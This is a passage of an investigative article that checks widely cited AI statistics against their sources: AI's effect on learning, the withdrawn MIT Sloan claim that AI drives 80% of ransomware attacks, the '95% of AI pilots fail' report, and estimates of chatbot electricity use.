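Whether the number reached governments is less clear. Plagiarism Today says the study has probably shaped AI policy but names no policy, and there seems to be no known ministry or UNESCO document that relies on it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries, was much more cautious in its main report on the subject. *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026) warns that chatbots that simply supply answers can improve students' work without improving their learning.

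### Other averages

Other meta-analyses remain after the retraction, but their estimates differ widely. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) pooled 22 publications and found an average effect of 0.573. *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* (Zhang) pooled 52 studies of generative AI and found 1.193. For mathematics alone, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) found an effect of 0.31 across 15 studies. They update their review as new studies appear, and the third version, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), estimated 0.40 across 24 studies, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.67. The largest of these averages is nearly four times the smallest, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which studies a reviewer includes.

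František Bartoš and coauthors tried to avoid this problem by analyzing the 1,840 individual results behind 67 meta-analyses. Their preprint, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, covers older educational software as well as chatbots. After adjustment for publication bias, the average effect was 0.196, about a third of the unadjusted figure. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect of a new study would probably fall, ran from −1.521 to 1.908. That range includes both severe harm and enormous benefit, so the average is of very little use to a teacher choosing a tool. In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, published on Code Acts in Education, Williamson uses this preprint and others to argue that the problem extends across the whole field.

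### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

In June 2025, five weeks after Wang and Fan's paper came out, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab posted a preprint called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Its message was the opposite, and it became just as famous. Many news stories presented it as evidence that chatbots damage people's minds.

The researchers recruited 54 people from universities around Boston and divided them into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and the third with no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Over three sessions the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain move together. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each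 of the other groups.

The claim about lasting effects came from a fourth session, for which only 18 people returned. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and those who had written unaided now used it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than practised unaided writers had, and the paper suggested they had built up a "cognitive debt".

Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers at the University of South Australia, offered a simpler explanation in The Conversation. The unaided writers had practised the task in three earlier sessions, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it unaided for the first time. A fair comparison would have given the ChatGPT users three unaided sessions too. In a comment posted in January 2026, Milan Stankovic and colleagues praised the project but raised concerns about the small sample, the analysis of the brain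 recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results.

Kosmyna and colleagues described their findings as preliminary, acknowledged that they had tested one chatbot on one kind of task with a narrow group of people, and called for larger and longer studies. On the project's website, they asked journalists not to write that ChatGPT makes people "dumb" or causes "brain rot". The result on quoting is believable, since people remember less of what they did not write. But weaker brain connectivity during an easier task is not an injury, and the experiment did not test whether anyone had become worse at learning.

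### What randomised trials have found

The best-known school trial shows why the choice of test matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran it in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025. Nearly a thousand students practised mathematics, some of them with a standard chat interface to GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Others had a tutoring version, which used teachers' notes and gave hints without revealing the answer. The rest had only their books and notes. Everyone then sat an exam without AI.

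During practice, students with the standard version scored 48% higher than those with no AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. On the exam, the standard group scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI, and the tutoring group scored about the same as them. A study that measured only practice scores would have reported large benefits from both versions, even though the standard group learned less and the tutoring group had no measurable gain.

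The editorial in the OECD report cites this trial and gives the practice gains for both versions, but then states that "students performed 17% worse once access was removed" without mentioning that this applied only to the standard version. A reader could easily conclude that the tutoring version caused the same decline.

A trial published in January 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, supports the same conclusion. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar coding library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Participants who had asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had let it write the code.

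Other trials found gains on tests that students took unaided. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 194 Harvard physics students to learn a topic from a purpose-built AI tutor at home or from an interactive class, then swapped the groups for a second topic. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time, even though the class already used effective teaching methods. But the trial covered only two lessons, and students took the test straight afterwards, so it doesn't show how much they remembered a month later.

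In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank (2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in which secondary students worked with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Students who won places scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI than those who missed out. The students who missed out got no after-school lessons, so the gain includes the effect of six weeks of extra teaching. That may not matter to a school deciding whether to run the programme, but the comparison mixes the effect of the chatbot with the effect of the teaching, a problem Lawson and colleagues also found in the studies Wang and Fan reviewed.

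Technology companies are also running trials of their own products. In 2025, Google and the British education company Eedi tested an AI tutor on 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Human tutors checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them. Pupils with the AI tutor solved the first problem on the next topic 66% of the time, compared with 61% for pupils taught only by human tutors. Google has an obvious interest in that result, and the trial was small, but it did test whether pupils could apply what they had learned to new material.

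The trials differ in too many ways for anyone to be sure why some found gains and others losses, but the gains mostly came where the tool or the lessons were designed to make students do the thinking. Nearly all the trials lasted weeks at most, and the Turkish, Harvard and Nigerian trials used versions of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A newer model might explain things better, but it would also be better at doing students' homework for them.

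## The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

Finding the faults in Wang and Fan's review required going back to dozens of separate studies, but a reader could find the faults in the ransomware paper with only its own tables and simple arithmetic.

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper dated 10 April 2025, claimed that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks. The paper came from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre at MIT's business school. Michael Siegel, who directs the centre, and Sander Zeijlemaker, a research affiliate there, wrote it with Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah, who worked for the cybersecurity company Safe Security. The centre took the paper down around the start of November, after security researchers ridiculed it.

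### What the 80% counted

The exact figure was 80.83%. To reach it, Siegel and colleagues named eight ransomware groups that they believed used AI, added up all the attacks by those groups in 2024, and divided by the total number of attacks in their data:

815 (LockBit) + 548 (RansomHub) + 314 (Akira) + 189 (BlackBasta) + 155 (ALPHV) + 93 (Cactus) + 84 (DragonForce) + 74 (FunkSec) = 2,272

2,272 / 2,811 = 80.8%

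The paper's table of these groups lists 189 attacks for ALPHV and 155 for BlackBasta, but the text beside it and a later table swap the two numbers. The error doesn't affect the total.

This calculation gives the share of attacks by groups that the authors had labelled as AI users. Once a group has the label, all its attacks count, whether or not anyone used AI in them. That is a bigger problem for ransomware than for most crimes, because many ransomware groups work like franchises. The core group supplies the software, and separate criminals, called affiliates, use it to attack victims. If one LockBit affiliate had asked a chatbot to tidy up one email in 2024, this method could have counted all 815 LockBit attacks as AI-driven.

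The result therefore depends heavily on a few labels. Taking the label away from LockBit alone would cut the share to about half.

| Groups labelled as AI users | Attacks in 2024 | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's eight | 2,272 | 80.8% |
| The eight without LockBit | 1,457 | 51.8% |
| The eight without LockBit and RansomHub | 909 | 32.3% |
| FunkSec only | 74 | 2.6% |

The total of 2,811 is also wrong or misleading, because it apparently covers only ten ransomware groups. A later table in the paper lists the "top 10 AI-associated" groups, which adds Play, with 340 attacks in 2024, and Medusa, with 199. The ten groups' attacks for that year add up to exactly 2,811, so the 80% does not seem to be a share of all ransomware attacks. The total even leaves out Clop, which Siegel and colleagues describe elsewhere as "a strong example of AI-powered ransomware".

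The 539 attacks treated as free of AI are exactly those by the groups Play and Medusa. But the later table lists both groups as AI-associated. If that label were right, the share of attacks attributed to AI would be 100%.

The paper is also inconsistent about dates. In one place it gives 2,811 as the number of attacks in 2023 and 2024 together, but the later table gives 2,811 for 2024 alone and another 2,751 for 2023. Using both years would barely change the result, since the eight groups would have 81.5% of the attacks. The table also gives RansomHub 117 attacks in 2023, although *StopRansomware* (2024), a joint advisory by the FBI and other US agencies, dates the group's start to February 2024. That figure may include attacks under the group's earlier names, Cyclops and Knight, but the paper doesn't explain this or name the source of its attack counts.

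### The evidence for the labels

Each of the eight groups has a footnote, and those for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta cite government advisories. These four groups account for three-quarters of the supposedly AI-driven attacks. Agencies publish the advisories to help defenders recognise a group's methods and the traces it leaves. The LockBit advisory, CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors*, came out in June 2023, so it could not show what LockBit did in 2024. The RansomHub advisory describes "an efficient and successful service model" that had attracted affiliates from LockBit and ALPHV, an explanation for the group's growth that does not involve AI. Siegel and colleagues quoted nothing about AI from any of the four advisories. Without those four groups, the share falls from 80% to 20%.

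Of the other footnotes, only FunkSec's cites a source whose title is about a group already using AI. That source is a report by the security company Check Point, and its title calls FunkSec an "alleged" top group. FunkSec had the fewest attacks of the eight groups. Akira's footnote cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is poor evidence about its attacks in 2024. The footnote for Cactus cites a security company's post about detecting the group's ransomware, and the one for DragonForce cites a page about an attack on a single business.

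The paper is also unclear about what counts as AI. It lists the older malware families Emotet and Ryuk as examples of "AI-like features", because Emotet guesses weak passwords and scans networks for badly configured machines. Ordinary software has done both for decades. The paper claims that LockBit's software uses AI models to decide when to strike, often at night or on a weekend, but criminals can choose those times without AI. It also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered. None of these examples directly enters the count of 2,811, but with such a loose idea of AI, the authors could have applied the label to almost any competent gang.

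### How the claim spread

The authors were the first to overstate their result. In the body of the paper, they attributed 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which is close to what they had counted. But they called the attacks "AI-Driven" in the title and wrote in the summary that AI drove 80% of them. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan told its members in *Newsletter #59* (2025) that researchers had determined 80% of attacks were "now powered by AI".

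MIT Sloan then promoted the figure to a wider audience in an article by Zach Church, its editorial director. The article was originally titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, an extract from a story in The Register, a technology news site. The blog Notaspampeanas reposted Church's article in September 2025 in *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence*, preserving much of the early version.

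The trade press repeated the claim the same month. SecureWorld's *When Ransomware Meets AI* called AI "today's norm in ransomware attacks". The security blogger Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial intelligence used in 80% of ransomware attacks*, wrote that criminals' adoption of AI had "outpaced predictions" and told readers where to download the paper. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* inverted the figure, and its headline also predicted that the 20% would shrink further in 2025. That headline treats Play and Medusa's attacks as the proven AI-free remainder of all ransomware, which is even further from what the researchers had counted.

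These writers could have checked the paper, but they did not invent the phrase "powered by AI". They got it from MIT.

### The objections

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of the groups on the list, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Beaumont mainly objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Beaumont also pointed out that Emotet had not existed for years.

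Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes another post, in which Beaumont argued that the companies that investigate break-ins keep finding the same familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is better evidence than anything in the paper, because it comes from people who examine real attacks. But it concerns how criminals get in, and a gang could break in with a stolen password and still use AI to write its ransom note. Beaumont also wrote as if the paper were only about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, but the paper used the term "AI" much more broadly.

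Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop WannaCry in 2017, criticized the definition in a LinkedIn post. He complained that a group seemed to count if it was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and that the authors never explained how they knew. Hutchins had tracked many of the groups himself and was sure that they did not use AI. That is hard to prove, since an outsider can't see every email that an affiliate drafts. But Siegel and colleagues made the claim, so they needed to provide the evidence.

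Hutchins added that several of the groups had stopped operating before 2023, one of them before OpenAI released the first GPT model in 2018. This is a fair criticism of the paper's examples, but it doesn't apply to the eight groups behind the 80% figure, which all have attacks recorded for 2024.

TechRadar also reported that Google's AI search summary described the figure as "not supported by current data". This adds very little evidence against the figure, because such summaries draw on what is already online, which by then may have included the critics' own posts.

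The critics also alleged a conflict of interest. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. Beaumont described it as a technical advisory board. That would be a much weaker tie, because advisers don't run the company.

The title page names Safe Security as Baxi's and Raajah's employer, but the body of the paper mentions neither the board seats nor the funding. The paper also recommends automated risk analysis to executives, citing a post on Safe Security's website about how the company is "transforming" cyber risk management. None of this shows that anyone distorted the numbers for money, but readers should have been told about the board seats and funding when deciding how far to trust labels that the authors barely explained.

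### The withdrawal

MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note saying that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the authors were working as fast as possible on a new version. He said the paper's main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now.

This was a considerable retreat, since the paper had the 80% figure in its title and was presented as offering "hard data and real-world evidence". Anyone who still needs a way to measure how many ransomware attacks use AI can't already know that the share is 80%, let alone 80.83%.

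The correction took almost seven months, although much of the press coverage came only in the last two. Readers of the corrected material could easily miss what had changed. MIT Sloan retitled its article, and the current version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, opens with an editor's note about removing references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews". The note doesn't mention the 80% figure or any criticism of it. The article still contains a passage, presented as a quotation from Siegel, on the need for a "proactive, multi-layered approach" that matches the withdrawn paper word for word.

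TechRadar's story on the withdrawal had the same byline as its first story. Pixel Envy found that the new story did not mention the first one, and that the first one had no correction. Someone who found the first story in a search would still read that only a fifth of ransomware did not use AI.

The promised revision does not seem to have appeared. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in the quarter covered by its *Newsletter #61* (2025), which mentions neither the paper nor its removal. Its *Newsletter #63* (2026), for the second quarter of 2026, lists plenty of new work by Siegel and Zeijlemaker but no new version of the paper. In May 2026 the note on Church's article still described the paper as being updated.

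### What is known about criminals' use of AI

Some criminals were using AI by 2024, and the withdrawn paper cites news reports from that year about malware that looked AI-written. Two of the centre's own researchers, its founder Stuart Madnick and Angelica Marotta, analysed more than 70 documented AI-related cyber incidents from 2023 to 2025, according to Newsletter #61. They were testing how well a United Nations treaty covered such incidents, not trying to count them all, but their figure is still far below 2,272 in a single year.

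Ransomware with AI built into it still seems to have been rare in the late summer of 2025. The security company ESET announced then that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware in circulation, which it named PromptLock. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports that it was a prototype by university researchers. The prototype ran an OpenAI model on the infected computer and had it write new malicious scripts for each attack. The technique worked, but ESET thought this was the first example, months after Siegel and colleagues had attributed thousands of attacks to gangs that used AI. However, ESET was looking only for AI in the malware itself, which would not reveal whether a gang had used a chatbot to write its emails.

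*Beyond the Hype*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, concluded that AI was "not (yet) fundamentally reinventing cybercrime". It argued that criminals usually change their methods when an old source of income dries up, and rarely just because a new technology is available.

More recently, Uren (2026) reported in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, published in July, that some ransomware operators were using AI to gain leverage over victims and extract larger payments. Uren's leading example was FulcrumSec, a group that began around September 2025 and makes its money by extorting victims over stolen data. This use of AI comes after the break-in, so investigators who record only how the attackers got in would miss it.

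Defenders also have less time to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that the time attackers take to exploit a newly discovered flaw was shrinking faster than the time organisations take to fix it. In June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, cut the deadline for patching the most dangerous flaws to three days. Sophos sells security products, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but CISA's order suggests that officials were worried too. Neither the finding nor the order shows what share of ransomware attacks involve AI.

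That share would be hard to measure even with good access to victims' systems, because a fluent phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Siegel and Zeijlemaker are now involved in a project, CyGENT, that aims to address part of the problem. Their centre and two partners won a €700,000 grant for it in January 2026, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #62* (2026). The researchers plan to use large collections of malware samples to distinguish "AI-driven threats from conventional ones", which the 2025 paper did not do.

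## The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail

The ransomware figure exaggerated what AI was doing. A few weeks before it reached the trade press, another figure with MIT's name on it made AI look almost useless to business. It came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a 26-page report from Project NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to work together. The report's summary opens by claiming that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return" from generative AI, despite $30–40 billion of spending on it.

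The report is dated July 2025 but became famous on 18 August, when Fortune ran Estrada's *MIT report* (2025). The full headline said that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. A pilot is a small trial that a company runs before deciding whether to adopt a tool. The report's data support neither the headline nor the summary.

### What the chart shows

The only visible source for the 95% figure is a bar chart about two kinds of AI. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, can help with almost any office work. Companies build or buy task-specific tools for particular jobs, such as reviewing contracts.

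| | Task-specific tools | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 60% | 80% |
| Piloted | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented | 5% | 40% |
| Successes as a share of those that piloted | 25% | 80% |

The last row is not in the chart, but anyone can work it out. The other percentages appear to be shares of all the organisations in the sample. If so, 40% never looked into task-specific tools, and another 40% looked into them without trying one. Only 20% ran a pilot, and a quarter of those succeeded:

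5 / 20 = 25%

The failure rate among organisations that ran pilots was therefore 75%. It reaches 95% only if one counts the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. Rob Wiblin, who criticised the report in an April 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, compared this to announcing that 95% of Tinder users have failing marriages when most of them have never been on a date.

The error began in the report itself. Just below the chart, Challapally and colleagues wrote of "the 95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". Elsewhere they gave 5% as the value of three different quantities: the share of pilots "extracting millions in value", the share of custom tools that reach production, and the share of enterprises with AI in their workflows at scale. If a company tries ten tools and keeps one, 90% of its pilots have failed, but it still counts as a success in a tally of companies.

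The chatbot figures are also hard to reconcile with "zero return". Four-fifths of the organisations that piloted a chatbot went on to implement it successfully (the report gives about 83%, perhaps because the chart shows rounded numbers). Those organisations make up 40% of the whole sample, yet supposedly only 5% got anything out of generative AI. The report sets chatbots aside on the grounds that they mostly improve "individual productivity, not P&L performance" (profit and loss), but it counts a productivity gain as a success for task-specific tools.

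### What counted as success

According to a note under the chart, a task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives had remarked on its "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact". A tool that saved a modest amount of money would not count as a success. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, made this point in a LinkedIn post soon after the report came out and said NANDA should release its full data or retract the report. Raynovich quotes the post at length in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*.

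The appendix gives another definition, "deployment beyond pilot phase with measurable KPIs". KPIs are performance targets, and a company could meet them without a marked effect on productivity or profit, so the two definitions could produce different counts.

Neither definition includes a time limit, although Wiblin says a project had to show its impact within six months to qualify. The six months come from the appendix, where the researchers report measuring return on investment six months after the pilot. It is unclear how they did this, since none of the interview questions printed in the report asks how long after a pilot the returns appeared.

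The criticism is still reasonable. Challapally and colleagues warned that six months might be too short to judge complex systems and might understate their success. They also found that large companies took at least nine months to move from pilot to full implementation. The research ran from January to June 2025, so a large company that began a pilot in autumn 2024 could easily have been partway through when it spoke to the researchers.

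The report also calls the chart's figures "directionally accurate" and explains that they came from individual interviews, not company records. It acknowledges that organisations might define success differently, that the sample might not be representative, and that companies willing to discuss their AI problems might differ from those that declined. The summary omits these sensible caveats and presents the 95% as a fact about organisations in general.

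Another pair of numbers doesn't fit with either 5% or 25%. Tools that companies developed with outside partners reportedly reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools they built themselves, so the overall rate for any mix of the two should be at least 33%. Deployment may have been an easier standard to meet than successful implementation, which would explain the gap. But a table just below labels nearly identical figures "% of Deployments". If that label is right, the figures show each approach's share of deployments, not how often it succeeded.

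### Three companies out of 52

Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They did not say which of these the chart covers. If it covers the 52 organisations, 5% is two or three of them.

Suppose it was three, or 5.8%. With so few successes, luck matters a great deal. One standard way to find the highest plausible success rate is to look for the rate p at which three or fewer successes among 52 companies would occur only 2.5% of the time:

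Σₖ₌₀³ C(52, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵²⁻ᵏ = 0.025

C(52, k) is the number of ways to pick k companies out of 52. The highest plausible rate is about 16%, and the matching calculation for the lowest gives about 1%. According to the appendix, confidence intervals, which are ranges of this kind, were calculated "where applicable", but the report doesn't print any.

The corrected figure of 25% is even less certain. A fifth of the 52 companies is about ten, and if three of those ten succeeded, the plausible range runs from about 7% to 65%. So 25% is the correct reading of the chart but a poor estimate of how often pilots succeed. If the chart combines the interviews and the survey, 5% would be about ten of 205 respondents, and the range for that figure would narrow to 2% to 9%. All these ranges assume a random sample, but the respondents were people who attend industry conferences and agreed to discuss AI.

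### From the report to the headline

Estrada made the sample sound much bigger by reporting 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The source of those numbers is unclear, although she had interviewed the lead author, Aditya Challapally. Kahn (2025) repeated them in the same magazine three days later, in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*. Estrada's article still gave the larger numbers in 2026.

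Estrada also changed the report's test of success. She wrote that about 5% of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", which is a much narrower test than the report's. She wrote that tools built in-house succeeded "only one-third as often" as purchased ones, but the success rates were 33% and 67%, so it was about half as often. She also reported that more than half of generative AI budgets went to sales and marketing, but the researchers had asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 between departments.

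Other journalists would have struggled to check this. According to Wiblin, the link to the report led to a Google form that asked for personal details and a reason for the reader's interest. The business author Tim Sanders filled it in and got no reply. Sanders also collected headlines from the following week, including "MIT Says 95% Of Enterprise AI Fails" in Forbes and one in Axios about zero returns for 95% of companies. He argues that none of them matched the findings. They don't match the chart, but the Axios headline is very close to the first sentence of the report's summary, so a reporter with a copy might have written the same thing.

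Nearly all the coverage called the report an MIT study, which made it sound more authoritative than it was. In December 2025 Kimberly Allen, MIT's head of media relations, confirmed that MIT researchers had taken part but said the report was unpublished and had not been peer reviewed. By then it was no longer on MIT's website, though copies with MIT's name on the cover were still easy to find elsewhere.

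### The authors' interest in AI agents

The report attributes the failures to a "learning gap", meaning that most AI tools don't remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. It recommends AI agents with memory and names NANDA among the frameworks that will help companies succeed. Wiblin points out that all four authors worked on agent technology. Two were MIT researchers, one was a product manager at Microsoft and one had founded a startup. The report acknowledges NANDA's involvement but has no conflict-of-interest statement.

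Kahn noted the same incentive but saw no sign that anyone had skewed the results. The authors may have believed in their own technology. Their survey is a better reason to doubt the diagnosis. They asked people at the 52 organisations to rate the obstacles to wider use of AI. Unwillingness to adopt new tools scored highest, followed by concerns about the quality of the models' output. Yet they wrote in the summary that the divide "does not seem to be driven by model quality".

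### The fall in technology shares

News coverage also linked the report to a fall in technology stocks. On Tuesday 19 August, the day after the Fortune article, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 1.5%. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 3.5% and the software company Palantir more than 9%. *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* (Nolan, 2025) said the report appeared to have "sparked in part" the selloff. A Financial Times story, quoted in Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks Hit By Concerns Over Future of AI Boom* (2025), said traders blamed the report for "some of the declines".

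Some investors clearly had the report in mind, but they had other concerns too. A few days earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested that investors might be caught in an AI bubble. *US tech-stock stumble shows vulnerability in AI trade*, a Reuters story in the Oman Observer, reported that technology shares had risen by more than 50% since April and that some investors wanted to lock in their profits before Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, spoke on interest rates that Friday. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported signs that investors were switching to shares that would gain more from rate cuts.

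AP's *Wall Street falls further from its records* (2025) explained Tuesday's fall without mentioning the report. The S&P 500, a broader index, fell that day for the third day in a row, so its decline had begun before Fortune's coverage. On Wednesday, an AP story carried in Value the Markets' *Wall Street steadies* cited a UBS executive's view that the report was "one possible contributor". The story added that the larger factor might be that prices had risen too far, too fast.

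The fall was also brief. On Friday Powell hinted at rate cuts and the Nasdaq jumped 1.9%, which left it down 0.6% for the week, according to RTTNews (2025). Scheid and Sabater (2025), writing for S&P Global, found that an index of 61 American AI companies lost about 1% over August. The report probably made a bad couple of days for AI shares somewhat worse, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the week's other events.

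### Later uses of the number

Werbach and Raynovich had both identified the problem with the chart by the end of August 2025, but the 95% figure kept circulating. The accounting and consulting firm EY repeated it in *Is India ready for agentic AI*, then reported that its own survey of 200 Indian companies showed "a decidedly different picture". EY sells consulting services, so its survey is not a neutral check.

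The number is also on the World Bank's website, in the slides for a guest talk in May 2026. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, Acemoglu (2026) used it as evidence that AI's effects on productivity were mixed. Daron Acemoglu had earlier praised Toner-Rodgers's study and later helped to expose it. On his slide, he attributes zero return to 95% of "enterprises investing in AI", but the chart's 95% includes organisations that had never investigated a task-specific tool. The talk doesn't represent World Bank policy, and his argument was mainly about the automation of jobs, but the slide has no caveat about the number.

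Readers could also get the impression that the Bank of England had endorsed the 95% figure. London Loves Tech's *Bank of England warns the AI boom could end in bust* gives the figure right after describing the Bank's warning, though it attributes the figure to MIT.

### Other surveys of failed pilots

Kahn defended the finding by citing earlier surveys with similar results. According to Kahn, the consultancy Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. These surveys make it believable that many pilots fail, and the chart's 75% falls between their figures.

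But they don't support the 95% figure, because they measured different things. Capgemini's figure counts pilots that never went into regular use, whereas a tool could be in daily use and still fail NANDA's test, which required a marked effect. Pilots are also meant to be a cheap way to find out what doesn't work. A company that drops nine tools after a month and keeps one that saves it millions has used its pilots well.

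Evidence against the claim can be just as weak. Raynovich, whose firm Futuriom keeps a database of more than 130 companies' AI projects, argued that so many documented gains made a 95% failure rate impossible. But he acknowledged that Futuriom deliberately looks for successes, and the failure rate could still be that high if enough other pilots failed.

### Evidence on returns in 2026

Good figures are lacking partly because companies have trouble measuring their returns. Ipsos' *Making AI Work for the D9+* (2026), a June report on a group of digitally advanced European countries, states that 62% of manufacturers and 56% of information and communications technology firms across the OECD cited estimating the return on investment as a challenge. Google, which sells AI, commissioned the report. Ipsos drew on a rapid review of existing evidence and conversations with experts, so the percentages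 may be older than the report.

A company may get a return from AI even if it can't estimate how much. The summary of *The GenAI Divide* blurs the difference between no return and no measurable return, using "zero return" in its first sentence and "no measurable P&L impact" two sentences later. A vice-president of procurement at a large pharmaceutical company, interviewed for the report, explained that even if a tool speeds up a team's work, it is hard to justify to a chief executive when it doesn't directly raise revenue or measurably cut costs.

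More data exist on how many companies use AI, but the figures depend heavily on who responds. The OECD (2026) reported that 20.2% of firms in member countries with available data used AI in 2025. In a survey of 1,993 firms by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% used it in at least one part of the business, and 31% of those were scaling it up. India's government cited McKinsey's figures in its annual economic survey, according to The Week's *Economic Survey 2025–26* (2026). McKinsey advises companies on AI, and its respondents were evidently much keener on AI than the average firm.

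Neither survey result measures returns, but the OECD's shows how little "95% of organisations" might mean. If only a fifth of firms use AI, about 80% get no return because they don't use it.

The Bank of England, which has no AI products to sell, remains cautious. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, acknowledges that AI could raise productivity in many industries but warns of "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains", according to Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*. The Bank was also unsure whether AI companies could make money from the technology.

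## The claim that a chatbot query uses ten times the electricity of a search

The claim that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search began as a rough estimate with caveats, a more respectable origin than that of the 95% figure. Others repeated it as fact, even long after it was out of date.

The estimate came from Alex de Vries, a doctoral student in Amsterdam who also runs a company that studies the side effects of digital technology. In *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *Joule*, de Vries (2023) calculated that a ChatGPT request took "at most" 2.9 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for about 17 minutes. Google had put an average search at 0.3 Wh in a 2009 blog post.

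### The arithmetic

OpenAI had not disclosed how much electricity ChatGPT used, so de Vries relied on SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. It had estimated that in early 2023 ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers to answer 195 million requests a day. Each server held eight Nvidia A100 chips and drew up to 6.5 kilowatts:

3,617 × 6.5 kW × 24 hours = 564 megawatt-hours a day

564 megawatt-hours / 195 million = 2.9 Wh per request

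Every number in this calculation is an assumption, and some are probably further from the truth than others.

| Assumption | Likely effect on the ratio |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT needs 3,617 servers, because requests and answers are very long | Too high |
| Every server runs at full power all day | Too high |
| Cooling and other overheads use nothing | Too low |
| The model has 175 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) | Unclear, since OpenAI had not published the size |
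| Users send 195 million requests a day | Unclear |
| A search still uses 0.3 Wh, as in 2009 | Unclear, since computers have become more efficient but search engines now use AI too |

The length of the answers matters most, according to *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in February 2025. SemiAnalysis had assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per request. Tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes, and 2,000 of them make about 1,500 words. In a collection of real chatbot conversations that Epoch AI cites, the average response was under 300 tokens. The missing overheads are small by comparison, perhaps 10–20%.

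De Vries also reached about 3 Wh by another method, which made the figure look more reliable than it was. In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Multiplying 0.3 Wh for a search by ten gives 3 Wh. But Hennessy was talking about cost, and electricity is only part of the cost of a query. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that he also had no connection with OpenAI.

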